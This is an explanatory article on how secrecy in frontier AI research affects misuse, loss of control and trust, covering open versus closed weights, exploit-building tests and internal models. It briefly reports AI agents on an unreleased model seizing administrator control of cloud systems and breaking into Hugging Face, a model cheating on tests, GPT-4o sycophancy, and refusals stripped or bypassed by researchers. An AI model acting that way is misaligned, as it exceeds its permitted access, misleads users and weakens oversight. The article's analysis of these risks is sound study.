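# Secrecy in AI research: its effects on catastrophic risk and on trust among developers

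## What is kept secret in AI research, and from whom

In closed artificial intelligence (AI) research, a developer withholds all or part of its methods, code, models or results from outsiders. Ten years ago the large AI laboratories published much of their work. Today the frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, keep much of it secret. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether this secrecy makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

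The case for secrecy rests on information hazards, the risks of spreading true information. A published method or downloadable model reaches attackers and careless rivals as easily as it does careful researchers. Critics answer that secrecy hides safety failures, gives developers grounds to suspect one another and splits the field into competing groups. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) describes an early version of this disagreement. Many people feared that one company would create artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work) and determine its values, while many others feared what bad actors would do with AGI code that anyone could run. Krakovna thought complete secrecy and complete openness both looked very bad.

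One proposed solution is for a single project to get so far ahead that no rival could catch it, which would give it time to be careful. The objection is that whoever ran such a project would hold a dangerous amount of power. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that secret development raises both the risk that people lose control of the technology and the risk that a few people gain too much control over it.

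In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or an illegitimate seizure of power. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop. In an illegitimate seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take control of a country or more without any right to do so. Secrecy affects these dangers differently. Restricting access to a model keeps it from terrorists, but does not stop it from acting against its developers' intentions inside the laboratory, and may benefit a group that wants to use it to seize power.

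Developers are in a race when they value being first so highly that they may give up safety for speed. Much of the argument about secrecy is about whether it makes a race less or more intense.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science (algorithms and insights), data, safety techniques, capabilities (what a system can do) and goals (what the organisation means to achieve). Each is a matter of degree, and Bostrom noted that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further. It could have run webcams and microphones around the clock so that outsiders could listen to its research meetings, or hired out its employees as consultants to other groups working on the same problems.

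He separated the dimensions of openness because he expected them to have different effects. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations. Openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities seemed to him helpful in the short run, because it spreads useful techniques cheaply, but he thought it could later tighten competition among developers close to building very advanced AI.

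Krakovna made a simpler distinction between technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She considered code more dangerous than papers because results depend on finely tuned settings and differences between computers, so a reader often cannot rebuild a system from a paper alone. She also suggested that a developer could publish the code for the objective function, which defines what the system optimises for, and withhold the optimiser. Outsiders could then judge the system's aims without being able to build it. The idea fits today's language models poorly because their behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text, and no short, readable objective summarises it.

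### Closed research and closed weights

Public debate about openness often concerns only a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model as open if anyone can download its weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. A closed model may be available only through a website or a programming interface (API), or only to its developer. A developer cannot undo the release of weights, because once copies are circulating it can no longer control who uses them or remove changes that others make.

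Developers can release a model's weights and still keep secret what data went into it and how they tested it. CSET points out that replicating a model takes access to nearly all its components and to the development process. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), university researchers scored companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that release weights, scored only 32 and 26. Open-weight developers still did better on average than closed ones, largely because of IBM's 95 and a good score for AI21 Labs, an Israeli company.

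A developer can also publish its methods but keep its weights secret. In 2020, OpenAI described the size, architecture and mix of training data of its GPT-3 model in a paper, but it kept the weights and sold access through an API. The two kinds of secrecy affect catastrophic risk differently, because keeping weights secret lets a developer refuse a dangerous request or cut off a user, while keeping methods secret slows down rivals who want to build something similar.

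### How the field closed

Around 2016, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the code. OpenAI, then new, had openness in its name, and one of its founders, Elon Musk, said the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI. Publishing also served the companies' interests. Bostrom observed that talented researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because publications built their reputations, and that firms did open research partly to keep up with the state of the art. Those motives could hold only while companies gained more from publishing their ideas than from keeping them proprietary.

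The first well-known refusal to release a full model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI warned that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text, as The Blaze has recounted. The company published a paper and a small version, then released larger versions in stages. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, but the episode set a precedent for withholding a model on safety grounds.

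OpenAI held back much more when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report gave test results and discussed risks but left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both competition and the safety implications of such models. Either reason could lead a company to withhold the same details, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. The same is true of most later decisions to withhold information.

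In May 2025, a CNBC article carried by NBC Los Angeles described the years of open publication at Meta, Google and OpenAI as over. More than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC of a shift from research to products after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The article also gives an example of why firms stop publishing. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Meta quickly built some of DeepSeek's techniques into its own Llama 4. Google released Gemini 2.5 that March and for weeks provided no model card, the customary document that explains how a model works and what its limitations and dangers are. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that in 2025 API access was the most common form of release and developers rarely shared training code.

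The transparency index offers a rough measure of the trend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. This third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), advised caution in reading the fall. Caution is warranted for both the fall and the earlier rise, because the researchers changed their methods in both years. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports, and much of that year's gain came from facts the companies had not previously made public. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy.

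Still, some of the retreat from disclosure was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM sells mostly to other businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues guess that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to earn an excellent one.

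### Models that never leave the building

The index covers flagship models, so it contains little information about internal models, which a developer uses but has not released to the public. These have become the most consequential secret. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in a 2026 risk report that it was using Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, heavily for coding and data generation. Only certain customers had access outside the company. Anthropic had called the technology too dangerous for the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In late May the company announced that it would release models of that level to all customers within weeks, once stronger safeguards were in place, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). This resembles the staged release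 of GPT-2, except that Anthropic was relying on the restricted model for its own daily work in the meantime.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model stronger than Mythos 5, "Model 2", which staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put Model 2's lead at about a month of ordinary progress on a general index of capability. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggested several respectable reasons for keeping it in-house: it might be specialised for internal tasks, it might be too dangerous to release,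 or its release might speed up other developers.

OpenAI is in a similar position. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of its models' perplexity on OpenAI's own code. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* pointed out that the graph showed a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. That autumn Axios also reported that both companies' unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones, according to a summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. An unreleased version of Claude had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anyone who judges the state of AI by the public models will therefore underestimate it, and only the developers can know by how much.

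### From whom

A secret can leak to one group while staying hidden from another. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed hidden from most of the United States Congress while Soviet spies inside it reported to Moscow. AI laboratories leak in more ordinary ways. Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important channel for ideas. This movement informs rival companies but not the public.

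When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, he wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Frontier laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets, and other companies' figures remain unavailable, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

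AI companies have sometimes withheld access to their models from governments as well. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their next models for testing before release. Companies also keep some work secret from their own employees. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space.

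What a company hides from the public it usually hides from rivals too, so each case below stands under the audience it most concerned.

| Withheld | From the public | From rivals | From government | From the company's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Training code for most models released in 2025, per Help Net Security | GPT-4's architecture and training method, 2023 | | OpenAI's o1 project, per the Financial Times |
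| Data | Training data behind most flagship models, per Wan and colleagues | | | |
| Capabilities | | OpenAI's perplexity record, until November 2026, per OpenAI | OpenAI's and Meta's next models, early 2024, per Politico | |
| Safety findings | Gemini 2.5's limitations and dangers, for weeks in 2025, per NBC Los Angeles | | | |

The empty cells are weak evidence of openness, because secrets kept from a government or from a firm's own staff become known mainly when an insider reveals them.

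A developer can also share information with a chosen outsider and withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the company may redact from its published risk reports and what access external reviewers receive. Anthropic asks those reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. One reviewer, METR, which evaluates AI models, had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence on automated research in February 2026. But METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that on this evidence alone it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk was very low.

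Governments also keep secrets about AI. The United States has a confidential framework for evaluating which frontier models companies may release. In September, Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost no outsiders know what it contains. After the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request and sued, officials handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus thought these revealed the framework only "very partly".

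## Keeping dangerous methods and models from attackers

Secrecy is most clearly useful against misuse. A criminal gang or terrorist group that cannot train a frontier model depends on what others release, so developers can limit what it has to work with by releasing less. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, asked whether AI researchers should delay or withhold some findings to prevent misuse. At the time, researchers who withheld results mostly did so to protect intellectual property.

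### From a discovery to an attack

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a model that can break into computer networks unaided. To do harm with this discovery, attackers must get the method or the model from a paper, code or downloadable weights. They also need the skill and computing power to use it, and they must get past any safeguards and strike before defenders have prepared.

If a developer publishes nothing, attackers have to make the discovery themselves. If it publishes a paper but no code or weights, they have to rebuild the system, and few criminals can afford to train a frontier model. If it offers the model only through its own website or API, it can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. It can also give defenders the model before everyone else.

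Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses most of these options. Training a model to decline harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried most that the model could combine software flaws into complete attacks. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April with the model's help, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old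 bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

A paper summarised in a post that Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduced also compares companies. Thirteen large American firms with early access disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected based on 267 Chinese technology firms without it. When the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the participants, so some might have improved even without early access.

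### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publication gives the same knowledge to people who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for judging which group gains more. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that publication helps attackers is not enough to decide whether to publish.

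Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or heard of it from other attackers, if they cannot understand it, or if they lack the money or know-how to use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in the zone depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who could not afford to train a model.

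Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers who are considering a risky publication ask what decision they want the whole field to adopt. Researchers often defend such publications by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, which every laboratory could use to excuse its own paper.

Defenders gain if a publication alerts them to a danger they had missed or helps them find a remedy. This helps little unless a remedy exists, enough people work on it, and it can reach everyone at a reasonable cost. Software usually meets these conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. So security researchers normally publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

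In other fields, publishing a dangerous method helps defenders less. There is still no vaccine against HIV, so a paper on how to make a virus that is similarly hard to vaccinate against might help defenders little. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems. Uranium enrichment is a harder case still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

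Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembled these fields more than it resembled software security. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't fix. Software that detects AI-made speech might help, but telephone companies might have to monitor calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors. The likely defenders include large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are better placed than most attackers to make a discovery without help from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant share of cases.

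Since 2020, much of the testing for dangerous abilities has focused on software hacking, which defenders can counter with patches. But AI has made patches less dependable. A published patch shows attackers the flaw it fixes, and they can exploit that flaw on every machine where the patch is not yet installed. Building an exploit from a patch used to take scarce expertise, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them.

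Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six successive releases for roughly $1,000 each. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), reported that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, and that the same approach failed on Google's Chrome after Epoch spent about $100,000. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, so defenders can still stay ahead of attackers, but they have less time than when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

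### The beliefs that divide the two camps

Some researchers hold openness as a principle and would oppose almost any restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, thought most of the disagreement came from more specific beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs.

People disagree about which risk is worse. Some worry most about malicious users, while others worry that restricting research will leave a few rich groups and countries in control of AI. They also disagree about whether restriction works. Sceptics say that if people want a technology badly enough, another group will build and release it. Their opponents reply that even a delay is useful if defenders use the time. A third disagreement was about whether future systems would require caution. Anyone who expected much more dangerous systems soon had reason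 to build cautious habits early, even if GPT-2 did not require them. Seven years later, models can attack computer networks, which has largely settled the third question, but the other two remain open.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also saw that a laboratory could cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to itself. They suggested that established institutions should govern publication decisions, as they do for some work in biology and computer security.

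### How secrets escape

Whether withholding works depends on how long the secret lasts. Theft is the simplest way for a secret to get out. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies it gets the product of the whole training run. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks protection against theft on five levels. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the third level or slightly below, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). Defences at that level withstand ordinary attackers but not espionage by foreign states, so a hostile government may still be able to steal closed weights.

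Securing a model's weights does not stop staff who change employers from taking what they know with them. A company can limit how much any one person learns, as OpenAI did with its o1 project, but it then loses some of the benefit of its researchers talking to one another.

A competitor can also use distillation, sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Ordinary customer access may be enough for this. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to a Reuters headline in Risky Business' *China closes AI vulndev gap as USA lifts Fable ban*. Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent distillation, but keeping the model internal leaves outsiders no answers to train on.

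Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. That would make sense if the stronger models had refused to write exploits, since Kimi K3 would have had few examples to learn from.

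Finally, outsiders can rediscover what a developer withholds. After OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe responded to this kind of argument by saying that far more people can rebuild a system from a paper than could have had the original idea. They added that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, including those much less capable than the best.

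How long a method stays secret depends on how many outside groups are capable of rediscovering it. Suppose *k* groups are working on the problem, and each independently rediscovers the method at an average rate of 0.5 a year. Their combined rate is 0.5*k* a year, so the expected time until the first rediscovery is 2/*k* years, and the chance that the secret lasts a full year is e^(−0.5*k*).

| Outside groups (*k*) | Expected exclusive period | Chance that the secret lasts a year |
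|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 61% |
| 2 | 12 months | 37% |
| 4 | 6 months | 14% |
| 6 | 4 months | 5% |

The rate of 0.5 is only an illustration. If theft and departing staff together leaked the method at a further rate of 0.5 a year, the expected period of exclusivity with one outside group would fall from 24 months to 12. With six groups it would fall only from 4 months to about 3.4. Guarding a secret closely therefore helps most when few others could find it for themselves. Real groups read the same papers and buy the same chips, so they may make the discovery at about the same time. The calculation covers only the loss of exclusivity. If the next group to make the discovery also keeps it secret, attackers still have to find it or steal it.

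### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in their *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography* that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

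Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives good reasons for announcing that the weaknesses exist while withholding the methods. Defenders can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But a great many organisations have to make the switch. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If the companies had published their methods at once, attackers could have used them long before most defenders had switched. The announcement warned defenders but left attackers to work out the methods themselves.

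Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put no one at immediate risk. It also helped cryptographers decide which schemes to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such work, because the world was choosing its new cryptographic standards.

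The December case also shows that one group's secrecy cannot stop another from making similar discoveries, because both companies made them while keeping their research private. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so this may not be strict rediscovery. Still, at least two groups could do such work, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. If six other groups could do it at the rate assumed above, the chance that none would succeed in the roughly seven months to the end of June 2027 is about 17%. With only one other group, it is about 75%.

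The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, called OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, stopping the research would mainly have deprived defenders of a warning.

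### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone with the hardware can have the same abilities without the safeguards. The lag between them therefore roughly measures the time defenders gain when a developer keeps its weights secret. In November 2024 Epoch AI put this lag at about a year, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months on average from January 2026.

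AISI measured models' hacking ability directly, using 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, and it got about as far in the simulated attack as a closed model nearly seven months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has run its own tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

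| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, per Tom's Hardware | Length of task | Best up to September 2026 | 4.4 months |

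The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private figures may be more accurate.

Models can also differ much more on the most dangerous tasks than average lags suggest. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, came much closer. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari,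 2026). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its partners in April, so on this measure they had about four months before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

The effective lag is longer for two reasons. AISI counts from a closed model's release, but developers now use some models internally for months before releasing them and never release others. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla found that the best open model able to run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top on a general index. However, attackers can rent computing power at a low price. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison.

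### Evidence of misuse

Tests leave little doubt that recent open-weight models would help an attacker. Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Scores on tests built from public code may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in software it has never seen.

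Anthropic showed that safeguards offer little protection once people have a model's weights. Its researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals while leaving most of its ordinary abilities intact. Using the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash and public information about two known flaws, they produced a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. The blogger jyn noted this motive in *a year to fix security* but thought the company was right. AISI, which sells no models, also met few obstacles from safeguards. It got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

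There is less evidence of actual harm. A security consultant told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that by June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a criminal who had set an AI agent running on DeepSeek to look for vulnerable servers and attack them without supervision. According to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*, the agent identified 84 servers running one program, downloaded an exploit and failed to get in, then failed against a second program. It took its exploits from public websites. DeepSeek made the work faster, doing in minutes what would normally take a person many hours.

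That case bears on how much risk open weights add beyond what attackers could already do with closed models, public exploits and their own skill. A model adds some risk if it makes a known attack cheaper, and much more if it lets a novice do what only experts could do before. The tests suggest that open-weight models are getting close to doing the latter in hacking, but they did not measure how many successful attacks have resulted. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so they are little evidence about biological weapons, where the case for withholding is strongest because there is no quick remedy.

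Z.ai took the danger seriously enough to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It first gave vetted security partners two weeks with the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is a short time to find and repair flaws, and the partners could do nothing about flaws that others discovered later with the same model.

### Help for defenders and safety researchers

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders also need capable models, and that restricted programmes reach only a few defenders. Project Glasswing began with large companies, and only one of the 13 in the comparison above was a bank. A hospital or small software firm can download GLM-5.3 without asking permission and run it on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send details of its security weaknesses to an outside company.

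Defenders have already used open weights in this way. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's models to help it win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, government agencies and other organisations.

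Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, called Delangue's claim overstated. He pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Shevlane and Dafoe made the same point about the difficulty of spreading a remedy, and it applies even if both sides have the same model. An open-weight model may find a hospital's security flaws quickly, but someone still has to repair old equipment while patients depend on it.

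The case for open weights in safety research holds whoever wins that contest, because some experiments require researchers to examine or change a model's internals, which they cannot do through an ordinary API. AISI says that some of its own research on model transparency depends on open weights. An outside researcher who has the weights can repeat a developer's experiment or try one that the developer would rather not see, and the developer cannot cut off access if the results are embarrassing.

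## Safety failures that outsiders cannot see

Measures that protect a model from attackers also block outsiders who would find its faults. A developer that publishes nothing depends on its own staff to notice when a safety test is badly designed or a model behaves dangerously, and the managers who decide how to respond also have to release products. Critics of closed research argue that this makes a catastrophe more likely, because mistakes that outsiders would have caught go uncorrected.

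### What outside scrutiny catches

When OpenAI released its o1-preview model, it published the tests it had used to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An independent analyst praised the company for sharing them but noted that they were multiple-choice questions standing in for the real task. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, the analyst could not tell from this evidence whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports its safety tests, so outsiders could not examine that model's tests in the same way.

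Outsiders can criticise a test using only its published result, but to replicate it they need the method and usually the model. Suppose a developer reports that a training technique stops its models from deceiving people. The technique may work only on those models, or it may teach them to deceive in ways that the developer's tests miss. Another laboratory could check by repeating the experiment, but only if it had the details. If the technique works and the developer keeps it secret, rivals go on training models without it.

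Secrecy also delays warnings, and biosecurity experts cannot plan for a danger they have not heard of. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in Transformer's article that companies should disclose a new ability soon after they notice it, so that the public has longer to prepare.

Even when a company knows about a problem, it may not act. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* reports that some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt "off", and that OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". The article also describes tightening deadlines across the industry and a memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge"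 their efforts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained. Employees who object to a model used only inside the company have no public complaints to support them.

In 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, feared that if models became dangerous within a few years, companies would not have time to prepare the safeguards they had promised and would break their own safety policies, at least in spirit. Outsiders can hold a company to such promises only if they can see whether it is keeping them.

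### Why an unreleased model can still do harm

Keeping a model internal guards against misuse much better than against loss of control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) argues that the research community understands internally deployed systems least. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a significant gap in what they could learn about how companies use AI internally.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes three ways a company's internal use of a model differs from public use. Staff may run the model with different settings, the model may have privileged access to the company's systems, and the company may give it work with higher stakes. Yet most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. When the public notices problems with a released model, the company often fixes them, but outsiders cannot see problems that arise during internal use.

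An internal model with access to company systems can tamper with them. A model can run as an agent, working towards a goal by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. On 19 July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this in a technical report the following month. Agents with internet access can also attack other organisations.

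People may also gain access to a model that its developer is withholding. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors found a way into the restricted Mythos model and let colleagues use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The group used the model without stealing its weights.

Stix and colleagues worry most that companies will use internal models to do AI research. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", but it also raised unresolved safety questions about systems that help build more powerful successors. If a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its developers', helps train the next model, it could pass on its flaws and weaken the tests meant to find them. As the work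 speeds up, people have less time to check each step. Internal models could also help a company's leaders gain power in secret.

The central argument of Kokotajlo's essay against secret AGI development is that only a small group inside the company could look for errors in the plan for controlling the system. Most of the world's experts would not know the plan existed. Transformer reported that Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagree about much else in AI policy, have argued together that sensible regulation is impossible if the public and many experts have "no idea what is being built".

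A developer that withholds a model can switch it off when something goes wrong. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face, which it could not have done if strangers had downloaded the weights. But OpenAI could have shut the model down just as easily if outsiders had known about it. A developer can restrict access to a model while telling the public what it can do and how it has failed.

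### The attack on Hugging Face

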